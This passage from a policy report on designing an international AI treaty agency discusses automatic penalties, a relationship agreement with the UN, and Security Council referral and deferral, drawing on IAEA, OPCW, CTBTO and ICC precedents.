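Syria's experience with paragraph 21 suggests that a promise of future penalties is worth little if someone must vote again to carry it out. A sentence in an AI treaty such as "the parties shall take appropriate measures in the event of non-compliance" would have the same flaw. To work without a second vote, a clause has to specify the penalty, the event that triggers it, the starting date and the vote needed to stop it. For example:

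> If the director-general reports that a state has not halted a prohibited training run within ten days of an order to do so, all parties shall stop exporting AI chips to that state on the fifteenth day, unless two-thirds of the governing board votes otherwise.

The parties can adopt such a clause in their own treaty without Security Council approval. It would bind only those parties, but it would cover most of the chip supply if the main chip-producing states joined. The Council could also adopt an automatic penalty (known as snapback) that binds all UN members, but only if no permanent member objected at the outset.

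This lesson rests on little evidence. Paragraph 21 is a single case, in which a permanent member was determined to protect an ally, and the automatic return of sanctions that the Council designed for Iraq in 1999 was never used. An automatic penalty might have deterred Assad no better, particularly if the states that traded with Syria had declined to apply it.

A government that can't block an automatic penalty will try to prevent the report that triggers it, so the director-general would face lobbying and perhaps threats. The trigger should therefore be something he can establish without much judgement, such as a missed deadline. But a state may miss a deadline for a harmless reason, which is a reason to make only modest, reversible penalties automatic, such as a pause in chip deliveries, and to leave longer embargoes to a vote.

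Some governments will refuse any automatic penalty, as Russia did in 2013. A possible compromise, based on the OPCW's decision of July 2020, is that a missed deadline automatically puts a named penalty on the agenda, but members still vote on whether to impose it. The accused state's allies could still defeat the penalty, but they would have to do so openly rather than by keeping it off the agenda.

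### Penalties within the agency's own power

The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and recommended trade restrictions. Russia opposed both steps and could have vetoed them in the Security Council, so the case shows that an agency can act when the Council is deadlocked. It offers no evidence that such penalties change a government's behaviour, because more than two years after losing its vote, Syria still had not completed any of the measures the OPCW demanded. Syria cooperated only under a new government, after rebels had overthrown the old one.

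The suspension was weak partly because Syria lost so little. A government prepared to use sarin will not give up its weapons to keep a vote in The Hague. An AI agency would need to control something its members want, such as shared computing centres, access to safety research, or certification that lets companies sell their models in all member countries. The treaty could also oblige members to apply collective measures approved by two-thirds of them, whereas the CWC only lets the conference recommend such measures. States may hesitate to give an agency that much power, and a country that produces its own chips and has a large home market could withstand most of these penalties. The penalties would probably work best against states that depend on imported chips or foreign computing.

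Penalties must not weaken inspections. The CWC rightly bars expulsion, and the conference left Syria's obligations unchanged when it penalised the country in 2021. An AI treaty should allow the agency to suspend a state's votes, offices and benefits, but never its duty to declare its data centres or admit inspectors. A harsh enough penalty could still drive a state to leave the treaty. Syria never left, perhaps because the OPCW's penalties did it so little harm.

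The treaty should also state that the agency may impose its own penalties and refer a case to the Security Council on the same day. The CWC does not require the OPCW to exhaust its own penalties before referring a case, yet the conference formally referred Syria's case only in November 2023, more than three years after the team's report on Ltamenah. Governments may treat a list of steps from mild to severe as a required order, and the accused state's allies can always argue that the next mild step deserves more time. The delay mattered less in Syria, where the Council already had the facts and Russia was ready to use its veto. In an AI case, a state could finish training a dangerous model while the agency was still considering whether to suspend that state's vote.

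## Drafting the relationship agreement with the United Nations

A referral clause binds the agency and its members but not the United Nations, which would not be a party to the AI treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), a treaty gives an outside organisation neither duties nor rights unless it consents. Under Article 35, an organisation takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly and in writing, under its own rules. The convention is not in force, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986). But the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) treats the rule as a fundamental principle of international law, so drafters should assume it applies anyway.

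The Security Council's provisional rules require the Secretary-General to pass on communications from states and UN organs. An agency created by treaty is neither, so it needs a relationship agreement in which the UN agrees to receive its reports, admit its head to meetings and share information. Without an agreement, a friendly government could still forward the agency's referral, and the Council could invite the agency's head to speak at any time, so the referral would probably be delayed rather than prevented. The OPCW had no such agreement from 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, until October 2000.

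The AI treaty should require the agency to conclude a relationship agreement with the UN and should set the agreement's minimum contents. Article XVI of the IAEA Statute, for example, authorises an agreement with the UN and requires it to provide for the IAEA to submit reports and to consider UN resolutions that concern the IAEA.

### Related organisations and specialised agencies

The UN Charter provides a standard route for specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, to establish a relationship with the UN. Article 57, in *Chapter IX*, covers agencies with wide responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates agreements with these agencies, subject to the General Assembly's approval, and then coordinates their work.

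The United Nations' *UN System Chart* of March 2025 lists the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission as "related organizations", along with the International Criminal Court, rather than as specialised agencies. This does not make them more independent, since the chart describes both groups as separate from the UN. The groups differ mainly in whom they answer to. Notes to the *UN System Chart* (2015) record that the IAEA and the OPCW report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, whereas the Economic and Social Council coordinates the specialised agencies.

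An AI agency with a referral clause should be a related organisation, because its most urgent reports would concern security. It would still have to agree on a division of work with other bodies, such as the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the several specialised agencies that already work on AI.

In 1957, the IAEA's draft relationship agreement with the UN made the agency "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The IAEA's negotiators deleted "primarily" and recorded in an exchange of letters that the agency would have "the leading position in this field". The UN kept its own rights and responsibilities under the Charter. An AI agency could accept a similar formula for most of its work, but it should insist on sole responsibility for inspections under its treaty, so that an accused state could not choose between two inspectorates.

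### Three agreements compared

The table compares the texts in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) and in two UN General Assembly documents, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition* (2001) and *Agreement to regulate the relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory* (2000). The CTBTO column covers the Preparatory Commission, which signatory states set up in 1996 to prepare for the test-ban treaty's entry into force.

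| Subject | IAEA, 1957 | OPCW, signed 2000 | CTBTO Preparatory Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | I.2: "autonomous international organization" | I.2: "independent, autonomous" | I.1: "standing as an international organization" |
| Reports to the Council | III: "shall report" non-compliance and "notify" the Council of questions within its competence | II.2: "shall" bring grave cases to the Council "through the Secretary-General" | IV.1: "may submit" reports to the UN organs concerned |
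| Help on request | IX: owed to the Council | II.3: owed to the Council and the General Assembly | II.3: owed to the UN |
| Head at Council meetings | VII.2: at the Council's invitation | V.2: by invitation, and "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" | III.2: at the invitation of the organ concerned |
| Agenda proposals | VIII.2: through the Secretary-General | VI.2: through the Secretary-General | VI.2: through the Secretary-General |
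| Confidential information | II: may withhold it, "subject to" the duty to help the Council | XIII: the same exception; both sides must protect what they receive | XIII and II.3: a similar exception; the UN must protect what it receives |
| International Court of Justice | X: the UN will enable the IAEA to seek advisory opinions | VII: each request goes first to the General Assembly | VIII: the commission supplies information to the court |

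### Independence and reporting

Recognizing an agency's independence has also had practical uses outside security. The CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* cites the relationship agreement, in force since 15 June 2000, as background to a contract for support services from the UN Development Programme. A new AI agency would need similar arrangements for staff, travel documents and offices long before it had a breach to report.

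The IAEA's agreement with the UN repeats the duty to report non-compliance in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, so the IAEA owes these reports to the UN as well as to its own members. Its report on North Korea in April 1993 met both duties. However, the agreement sets no deadline for reporting, and it does not help the UN if the IAEA's board declines to find non-compliance.

The IAEA must notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, whether or not a breach has occurred. This duty appears to add a safeguard, and in practice the same idea has also limited which violations are reported. Jenkins explains in the Arms Control Association article that board members ask whether a violation affects international peace and security before they report it, and he finds support for this approach in the Statute's duty to notify. An AI agreement should state that the duty to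 notify adds to the duty to report and does not limit it.

The OPCW agreement sends every referral through the UN Secretary-General, who has no express power to withhold one but also no deadline for passing it on. In July 2020, passing on a referral took less than a week. Article IV.3 separately covers penalties, requiring the director-general to inform the Council of measures taken under Article XII of the convention if the conference instructs him to. This allowed the conference to send the Council its April 2021 decision suspending Syria's rights without a formal referral. An AI agreement could keep these two channels, but it should require the Secretary-General to circulate a referral by the next working day.

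The CTBTO agreement has no equivalent of either channel. It allows the commission to report on its activities but does not mention the test-ban treaty's referral clause, which is not yet in force.

### Requests, meetings and agenda items

All three organisations must help the UN on request, and this duty has probably mattered more than the reporting articles. UNIDIR points out that when the Council used resolution 687 to enlist the IAEA in Iraq, it addressed its request to the director-general rather than to the board, which had not yet ruled on Iraq's compliance. The IAEA agreement requires "the Agency" to cooperate but does not specify which organ should respond. An AI agreement should make the agency's head responsible for responding, so that the board could not delay a response by failing to meet or agree.

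The OPCW acted on its version of the duty after September 2013, when the Council asked for monthly reports on Syria. Its agreement also contains a less familiar provision that drafters of an AI agreement should copy. If someone may have used chemical weapons in a state outside the convention, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and, on request, put its resources at his disposal. In August 2013, before Syria had joined the convention, OPCW inspectors served on the UN mission that investigated the Ghouta attack. An AI agency could lend its inspectors to the UN in the same way if a dangerous system appeared in a state that had not joined the treaty. The UN would still need that state's consent or a binding Council decision for the inspectors to enter.

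The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW may attend the Security Council only by invitation. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, briefed it on the inspections in Iraq on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the American-led invasion. The OPCW's director-general also needs a mandate from the organisation's Executive Council. The treaty creating an AI agency should specify whether the agency's head may speak to the Security Council without the board's approval. If it grants that freedom, the relationship agreement must not take it away.

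The right to propose agenda items adds little. The Secretary-General brings the proposal to the relevant organ, and the Council still decides what to discuss. Member states can propose items without an agreement. The Netherlands asked the General Assembly to discuss cooperation with the OPCW in 2000, according to the United Nations' *Organizational, administrative and other matters*, and Austria had done the same for the CTBTO's commission a year earlier. An AI agency should still have this right, in case no government wants to be seen raising a complaint against a powerful state.

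### Advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice

An advisory opinion could answer a disputed legal question, such as whether a government may cite national security to keep inspectors out of a data centre. Such opinions are not normally binding, but they would make it harder for governments to keep using a weak legal excuse.

The IAEA's relationship agreement has the most useful article on advisory opinions, because the UN promised to enable the agency's board or General Conference to request them from the International Court of Justice. The OPCW must submit each request to the UN General Assembly, where the accused state's allies could campaign against the request. The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission gained no right to ask for an opinion.

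Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever requested an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The court usually takes many months to deliver one, so this article would be more useful for clarifying the treaty between crises than for handling an urgent referral. An AI agency should seek a standing authorisation like the IAEA's. However, neither the IAEA nor the OPCW may ask the court about its own relationship with the UN, so neither could request an opinion to challenge the UN's failure to circulate a referral.

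### Model weights and trade secrets in a referred file

The IAEA and the OPCW may normally withhold information if they judge that releasing it would break a confidence, but their duty to help the Security Council overrides this right. Both agreements from 2000 require the UN to keep the information secret, but the IAEA agreement does not.

The model safeguards agreement, by contrast, limits what the IAEA may disclose. Paragraph 5, quoted by UNIDIR, requires the IAEA to protect "commercial and industrial secrets" and not to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It makes an exception for specific information that the board needs, but the quoted text makes none for the Council. Paragraph 19 allows the board to report to the Council but does not specify how much evidence it may send with the report. An AI treaty should name the Council as a permitted recipient and specify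 what it may receive. Otherwise an accused state could argue that the agency broke its own secrecy rule by sending the evidence.

Commercial secrets are hard to protect in the Security Council. Fifteen governments receive its papers, and five of the elected members leave at the end of each year, so a file still under discussion in January may reach twenty governments. Some of them would have AI companies that compete with the one under investigation. The greatest danger is a leak of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. A description of how inspectors got a model to help design a pathogen could also be dangerous, even if it revealed no trade secret.

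The Council faced a similar problem in December 2002, when Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received the full text, while the ten elected members received an edited version without the details that could help someone build weapons. All five permanent members already had nuclear weapons, so they had little to learn from the nuclear details. That reasoning fails for AI, because the permanent members include the United States and China, whose companies would gain the most from each other's secrets. All fifteen members should therefore receive the same file.

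The agency could divide the evidence by sensitivity:

- A public summary would contain the finding, the estimated training compute with its margin of error, and the accused state's reply.
- A restricted annex would contain chip counts, power records and inspection logs, after the agency had removed chip designs and details of training methods.
- Model weights, training code and the results of dangerous-capability tests would stay at the inspected site or with the agency.

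The agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence it withheld. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. An expert who later examined the evidence could confirm that nobody had altered it since the referral, but the hash could not show that the original records were accurate.

Secrecy has a cost, however. All ten elected members abstained on Russia's complaint in 2022, six of them because they considered the evidence insufficient, and heavy editing could make a true case look just as thin. The relationship agreement should therefore let experts check the sensitive evidence on the Council's behalf. A possible article reads:

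> The Agency shall give the Security Council the information it needs to assess a referral. The Agency shall not transfer model weights, training code or instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability, but shall arrange for independent experts to examine them on site and report their conclusions to the Council.

The governing board should approve a list of experts in advance, and the accused state should be able to reject only a few of them. If the parties left the choice until a crisis, the accused state could delay the referral by objecting to every name.

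This article would limit what the Council could demand from the agency, but it could not limit the Council's powers over states. Under Chapter VII, the Council could still order a government to surrender or destroy a model, much as it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons.

### Secure briefings

The agreement should require the UN to provide a secure room at its headquarters, where Council delegates could read numbered copies of the restricted annex without phones or cameras. The inspectors could then brief the Council and take questions in a closed meeting. An accused state without a Council seat should still be able to see the evidence and answer it. The agency could withhold a whistleblower's name, but a case based mainly on one anonymous person's account would be hard to defend.

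Companies would want a remedy if their secrets leaked, but they would have trouble suing the UN, which has legal immunity, or a foreign diplomat. The agreement could require a joint investigation of any leak and let the agency restrict the responsible delegation to the public summary. A permanent member that lost access could retaliate by voting against the agency's next referral, but without some penalty the rules would depend entirely on trust.

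### Starting before the treaty is in force

Ratifying an AI treaty could take years, and developers could train the systems it is meant to limit in the meantime. The agency should therefore establish its relationship with the UN before the treaty takes effect.

The main precedent is the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, which has the legal standing of an international organisation even though the test-ban treaty is still not in force. The General Assembly called for a relationship agreement in December 1999 and approved it on 15 June 2000. According to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*, this was the first relationship agreement the UN had concluded with a preparatory commission.

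The IAEA's founders also started early. The General Assembly authorised talks in January 1957 (United Nations, 1957), and the IAEA's Preparatory Commission negotiated the draft before the agency held its first General Conference. The agreement took effect on 14 November, ten months after the Assembly authorised the talks. The OPCW's agreement took more than four years, from the Assembly's first request in May 1997 to its approval in September 2001.

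The OPCW shortened the wait by applying its agreement provisionally from the day of signature, 17 October 2000, almost eleven months before the Assembly approved it. An AI agency could combine these methods by having its preparatory commission negotiate the agreement and having both sides apply it provisionally once they had signed.

The parties could also apply parts of the AI treaty itself provisionally, such as the duties to declare data centres and admit inspectors. Article 25 of the 1986 convention allows this for treaties with international organisations, and the 1969 Vienna Convention has the same rule for treaties between states. By default, a state can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, and it could do so as soon as inspectors asked to see a suspicious site. But both conventions let a treaty provide otherwise, so an AI treaty could require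 six months' notice and continue inspections during that period. Some governments would need their parliament's approval before accepting such a rule.

The CTBTO precedent covers monitoring and cooperation, but not referral. The commission's sensors detected North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later under its Charter powers. It did not need a referral or a finding that North Korea had broken the test-ban treaty, which North Korea had not signed.

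An agreement with an AI preparatory commission should go further and require the commission to notify the Council of dangerous activity its monitoring reveals, a duty modelled on the IAEA's. The commission could not accuse a state of violating a treaty that was not yet in force, but it could report that a large training run was under way and that the government had refused to explain it.

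## Letting the Council send cases to the agency or suspend them: the Rome Statute

Under most of the arrangements described so far, an agency reports a problem and the Council decides whether to respond. The International Criminal Court (ICC) also accepts cases from the Council and may have to suspend its work at the Council's request. The court's governing treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, took effect on 1 July 2002. The relationship agreement between the UN and the court (UN, 2004) sets out how they communicate.

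| Link | Rome Statute | Relationship agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Article 13(b): the Council, acting under Chapter VII, may refer a "situation" to the prosecutor | Article 17.1: the Secretary-General sends the decision and relevant documents "immediately" |
| Deferral | Article 16: the Council, acting under Chapter VII, may stop an investigation or prosecution for 12 months, and may renew the request | Article 17.2: the Secretary-General sends the request "immediately" |
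| Non-cooperation | Article 87: the court "may" report an uncooperative state to the Council, if the Council referred the matter | Article 17.3: the Council "shall inform" the court of "action, if any" |
| Funding | Article 115(b): the UN may contribute, particularly to the cost of Council referrals, if the General Assembly approves | Article 13: left to "separate arrangements" |

The court can normally try a crime only if it took place in a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction or the accused is a national of such a state. Article 12 of the statute lifts that condition for Council referrals, so the court can act in a state that never joined. The Council refers a whole situation, such as a conflict, and the prosecutor chooses whom to investigate.

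### The referrals of Darfur and Libya

The Council has referred two situations, both in states outside the court. On 31 March 2005 it referred Darfur, the region of western Sudan where government forces and allied militias were attacking civilians. *Resolution 1593* (UN Security Council, 2005) passed by eleven votes to none, and Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained (Sudan Tribune, 2005). On 26 February 2011 all fifteen members voted to refer Libya in resolution 1970 (UN, 2011). That referral covered events from 15 February, only eleven days before the vote. An attempt to refer Syria failed in May 2014, when Russia and China vetoed a draft that thirteen members supported.

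Both resolutions exempted some foreigners from the court's jurisdiction. If a state that had not joined the court sent personnel on a Council-authorised operation in Sudan or Libya, only that state could prosecute them for crimes connected with the operation, unless it waived this right. Brazil voted for the Libya resolution but expressed strong reservations about the exemption. India, which had not joined the court, stressed the exemption's importance. The United States probably would not have consented to the resolutions without the exemption, since it had opposed the court's jurisdiction over its personnel from the start.

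The duty to cooperate was also narrow. Resolution 1970 ordered the Libyan authorities to cooperate fully with the court but only urged other states to do so. The arms embargo in the same resolution bound every UN member, so the Council could have imposed a general duty to help the court if its members had wanted one.

On 6 October 2025, the court's judges delivered the first conviction in a situation referred by the Council, according to the Assembly of States Parties (2025), the body of ICC member states. The judges convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, more than twenty years after the referral.

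### Sending inspectors to a non-party's data centre

An AI treaty could contain an equivalent of Article 13(b). Suppose a developer moved a prohibited training run to a data centre in a state that had not joined the treaty. The Council could order the state to admit the agency's inspectors, much as it gave the IAEA extra powers in Iraq, and the treaty would authorise the agency to inspect. The state would have to comply because of its duty to obey the Council. ICC judges relied on the same duty when they held that Sudan had to cooperate with the court, which it had never joined.

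This power would make it harder for a state to attract developers by staying outside the treaty. The Council would also not have to create an inspectorate in the middle of a crisis. But the veto would shield the permanent members and their allies, and many governments would resent that. Both situations the Council has referred to the ICC are in Africa. According to the UN, Ethiopia's representative told the Council in 2018 that the court's conduct across the continent had left a bad impression.

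The power is still worth including, and the resentment should be milder if the leading AI states had joined the treaty and were open to ordinary inspections. But the treaty should state what kind of mandate the agency expects from the Council:

- The mandate should cover every relevant site in the state, whoever owns it. American companies run data centres in many countries, so an exemption based on the owner's nationality could exclude the very building that inspectors need to see.
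- It should oblige all UN members to help. Chip sellers, cloud companies and banks in other countries may hold the best records of what the data centre bought and ran.
- It should let inspectors examine earlier work. The Libya referral covered events from 15 February 2011 onwards, but a cut-off date could hide the training on which a newer model was built.
- The agency should choose the sites, as the ICC's prosecutor chooses the suspects.

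The treaty cannot stop the Council from writing exemptions into a resolution, but it can let the agency's governing board decline a mandate that contains them. Automatic refusal would be too rigid, because a partial inspection may be better than none, and the 2005 Darfur referral might never have passed without its exemption.

### Paying for the Council's referrals

In both referrals the Council declared that the UN would pay none of the costs, leaving them to the court's members and voluntary donors. Yet Article 115 of the Rome Statute gives the decision on UN funding to the General Assembly, which also controls the UN budget under the Charter. In 2011 five of the Council's fifteen members had not joined the court, as India pointed out in the debate, so they were voting for work they would not have to fund.

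In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she had put investigative work in Darfur on hold. She cited overstretched resources and the Council's "lack of foresight on what should happen in Darfur" (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *ICC asks Security Council to act on the Sudan's non-cooperation over Darfur*). She also needed states to arrest the suspects, so more money alone would not have solved her problem.

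An AI agency should settle funding before it receives its first mandate. Its relationship agreement could require the UN to reimburse the cost of any inspection the Council requests, up to a fixed limit. The limit is there because large contributors to the UN budget might object to an open-ended commitment. The General Assembly would approve this obligation along with the agreement, before anyone knew which state inspectors would visit. The agency would also need a reserve fund so that inspectors could set out before the reimbursement arrived.

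The treaty could go further and forbid the agency from accepting unfunded mandates. That would protect its budget, but it would also give any government that opposed an inspection a reason to withhold money. The board should be allowed, but not required, to decline an unfunded mandate.

### How deferral became an exemption for peacekeepers

The negotiators of the Rome Statute disagreed about whether the court should need the Council's permission to prosecute. Under a 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission, the court would have needed the Council's consent to prosecute anyone over a situation that the Council was handling under Chapter VII. A permanent member could therefore have blocked a case by vetoing that consent. Under Article 16 of the Statute, the court may instead proceed unless the Council asks it to stop. Such a request needs nine votes and no veto, so one permanent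 member can prevent a deferral but cannot impose one.

A deferral can fail even if no permanent member opposes it. In November 2013 a draft resolution to defer the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president received seven votes, and the other eight members abstained.

But a permanent member can press for a deferral by vetoing a different resolution. In 2002 the United States, fearing political prosecutions of its peacekeepers, blocked an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia. On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422, then extended the mission. In the resolution, reprinted by the UN (2002), the Council asked the court to refrain for twelve months from pursuing peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court over their conduct in UN operations. The Council also said it intended to renew the request every July "for as long as may be necessary". Canada, Brazil,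 New Zealand and South Africa, which had objected, warned that annual renewals would amount to a "perpetual obstacle" to the court.

At the time there was no case to defer. The American Society of International Law's *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court* questions whether Article 16 allows such blanket requests before anyone has contemplated an investigation. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council in June 2003 that the article was meant for more specific requests about a particular situation (UN 2003). Liechtenstein said the Council had invoked Chapter VII without identifying any threat to the peace. The Council nevertheless renewed the exemption that day in resolution 1487, by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining.

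In June 2004 the United States stopped seeking a third year of the exemption because it could not find enough support (RFE/RL 2004). By then American soldiers' abuse of prisoners in Iraq had become a scandal. Annan said that renewing the exemption would discredit the Council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Bid to Exempt Troops From Global Court*. The exemption lapsed at the end of the month.

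The twelve-month limit allowed the exemption to end, because the United States could have vetoed any decision to end an open-ended one. An expiry date is therefore valuable in an exemption from inspection, although it is dangerous in an inspectorate's mandate, as the Syrian chemical weapons investigation showed.

### Whether the Council should be able to suspend an inspection

The best argument for a deferral clause in an AI treaty is diplomatic. If a government offered to halt a training run while it negotiated, a sudden inspection could wreck the talks. Some states may also refuse to join unless a political body can stop an inspection that might provoke a military confrontation.

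Even without a suspension clause, the Council could use Chapter VII to order governments not to admit the inspectors, and the Charter would override the AI treaty. A clause could at least encourage the Council to observe some limits. Resolution 1422 is modest evidence for this, since it stretched Article 16 to cover peacekeepers in general but kept to the article's twelve-month period.

The risk is greater for an AI agency than for a criminal court. A prosecutor can often resume a case after a year, although witnesses may have died or changed their minds. If an AI inspection stopped for a year, the developer could finish the training run, copy the model and delete the records. The Rome Statute does not require anyone to preserve evidence during a deferral. The veto would offer little protection if the United States and China both wanted to keep inspectors out of their laboratories. They would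 need seven more votes and no veto from the other three permanent members. That would be hard to get but possible, as the unanimous vote in 2002 shows.

An AI treaty would be safer without a deferral clause. If the leading states insist on one, it should apply only to a named inspection and last for days rather than months. For example:

> The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, may request the Agency to postpone a specified inspection for up to fourteen days. The Agency shall comply only while the training run remains halted and the Agency's monitoring devices continue to operate. Each renewal requires a new request. No request may exempt a class of states, companies or facilities.

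The monitoring condition is essential because, without it, the agency could not tell whether the run had restarted. A state that switched off the monitoring devices would lose the postponement. The agency should also remain free to report to the Council while an inspection is on hold.

Some governments may want the Council to consider a sensitive inspection before it begins. The Rome Statute's rules on the crime of aggression offer a better model than Article 16. Under Article 15 *bis*, the prosecutor must first check whether the Council has determined that a state committed an act of aggression, and must notify the Secretary-General. If the Council makes no determination within six months, the prosecutor may go ahead with the judges' permission, unless the Council has requested a deferral. An AI agency could use the same rule with a waiting period of a few days, so a deadlocked Council could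 not hold up the inspectors.

### Findings that the Council left unanswered

Between 2010 and 2017, ICC judges sent the Council at least ten findings that a state had failed to cooperate. All but one concerned Darfur, and most arose because a government had received Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, without arresting him. This count excludes earlier notices that only informed the Council of his visits, as well as a finding against Jordan, because appeals judges cancelled that referral in 2019.

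The Council took no action on any of them, the prosecutor said in the ICC's *Statement to the United Nations Security Council on the Situation in Darfur*, which she delivered after Bashir had again visited Djibouti and Uganda. The judges had already reported both countries over visits in 2016. In March 2015 they had also reported Sudan, explaining that the court had no means of enforcing its decisions and expected the Council to follow up. Sievers and Daws found no public response from the Council when it met on Darfur eight days later.

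Bensouda argued that the Council had a duty to act on such findings. In UN News' *Justice for crimes committed in Darfur must not be sacrificed*, she warned that its inaction had emboldened some states to take pride in disregarding its authority. The relationship agreement offers little support for her argument, because the words "action, if any" clearly allow the Council to do nothing. Some members also disputed the findings' legal basis, with Russia maintaining in 2018 that Bashir had immunity as a state official.

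The Council's silence eventually affected the ICC judges' decisions. In 2017 they found that South Africa had wrongly failed to arrest Bashir, but they chose not to refer the country to the Council or the Assembly. An ICC statement to the Council gives several reasons, including that South Africa had tried to consult the ICC and that South African courts had ruled that the government broke the law. The ICC judges also considered that previous referrals had produced no result.

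In 2013 the Council expressed its commitment to "effective follow-up" of its decisions on the court. The Assembly of States Parties (2025) was still reminding it of that statement in December 2025. The UN reported that in 2016 Bensouda urged the Council to consider New Zealand's proposal for a structured way of responding to findings.

The Assembly cannot impose sanctions as the Council can, but it has its own procedure for calling states to account. After the court found that Italy had failed to surrender a Libyan suspect, Osama Njeem, the Assembly's bureau invited Italy to a meeting on 1 April 2026 to explain how it would cooperate in future. The bureau must also report to the Assembly's next session, according to Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy's non-compliance* (2026).

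An AI agency should therefore report any refusal of a Council-ordered inspection to its own members as well as to the Council. Repeated reports that get no response could make the agency look weak. But if it stopped reporting, the Council's members would no longer have to explain their inaction, and the agency would lose a public record that might matter when the Council's membership or politics changed.

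The relationship agreement could replace "action, if any" with a duty to reply within 30 days, stating whether the Council would act and, if not, why. The permanent members might reject this wording, and nobody could force the Council to comply with it. The resolution ordering the inspection could provide a stronger safeguard by including an automatic penalty for refusal, such as a ban on chip exports. Members that supported the inspection would find it harder to object to the penalty then than after a refusal, when the host state would be lobbying them.

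The agency's officials must also be able to brief the Council. In February 2025 President Trump authorised asset freezes and entry bans against ICC officials, according to Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Note for the Twenty-Fourth Session* (2025). The court's deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, could not brief the Council in person on Darfur in January 2026 or on Libya in May. She attributed her absence in May to the lack of a US visa, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Safeguarding Civil Society Participation at ASP25* (2026). An AI agency's relationship agreement should guarantee its officials the right to brief the Council by video, so that the UN's host country could not exclude them by withholding a visa.

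## Giving the agency's head a direct line to the Council

An agency head who can brief the Council only by invitation may have no way to warn it of something new. If a dangerous training run began between meetings of the governing board, the head would have to wait for the board to meet, hear the accused state and vote. An AI treaty could let the head send the Council an alert before the board has voted. The head would report facts that need urgent attention but would not find that a state broke the treaty or ask for sanctions, and the board would still decide whether to make a referral.

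### Article 99 of the UN Charter

The UN Secretary-General already has a power of this kind. Under Article 99 he may bring to the Council "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. He needs nobody's approval and does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* (Sievers and Daws, 2026) points out that the Council's president must then call a meeting, under Rule 3 of its provisional rules. But the members still have to adopt an agenda, which takes nine votes if anyone objects.

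Secretaries-General have often raised a crisis without mentioning Article 99, so counts of how often they have used it range from four to more than a hundred. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts four express uses.

| Letter | Crisis | Council's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | Breakdown of order in the newly independent Congo | Met the same day and authorised military assistance the next | The war continued |
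| November 1979 | Iran's detention of American diplomats | Met two days later; unanimously called for their release on 4 December | Iran held the hostages for 444 days in all |
| August 1989 | Heavy fighting in Beirut | Met the same day and issued a statement calling for a ceasefire | The civil war ended in 1990 |
| December 2023 | The war in Gaza | Met two days later; the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution | The Council first demanded a ceasefire in March 2024 |

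In his letter of 6 December 2023, António Guterres warned that public order in Gaza could soon collapse and appealed for a humanitarian ceasefire. The United Arab Emirates then circulated a draft resolution demanding one. On 8 December, thirteen members voted for it and the United Kingdom abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The Council had discussed the war two days before the letter arrived, so its members already knew about it. An alert about a hidden AI project could have more effect, because it would give members information they lacked.

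A less formal warning is easier to ignore. In March 1976 Kurt Waldheim wrote privately to the Council's president about the civil war in Lebanon without citing Article 99, and the Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. According to Sievers and Daws, the New York Times suggested that he had avoided citing Article 99 because doing so would have forced a meeting that Arab governments did not want.

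Rule 3 does not cover the head of a treaty agency. The relationship agreement could require the Secretary-General to forward an alert at once, but it should leave him free to decide whether to invoke Article 99. Rule 2 is a more dependable route. It requires the president to call a meeting if any Council member requests one, and the AI treaty could require every party with a seat on the Council to make that request after an alert.

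### What the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW may do

The IAEA's director-general works under the control of its board, but he can speak publicly, and the Council can invite him without waiting for a referral. The Council heard from him on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, although the board had not yet reported Iran to it.

The current director-general, Rafael Grossi, briefed the Council again on 27 October 2026. It was his first briefing since the board reported Iran the month before, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. He said that the IAEA "has not been able to verify that there has been no diversion", which closely follows the wording of the trigger in paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that Russia and China voted against the agenda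 for the meeting, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The vote was procedural, so the other eleven members carried it.

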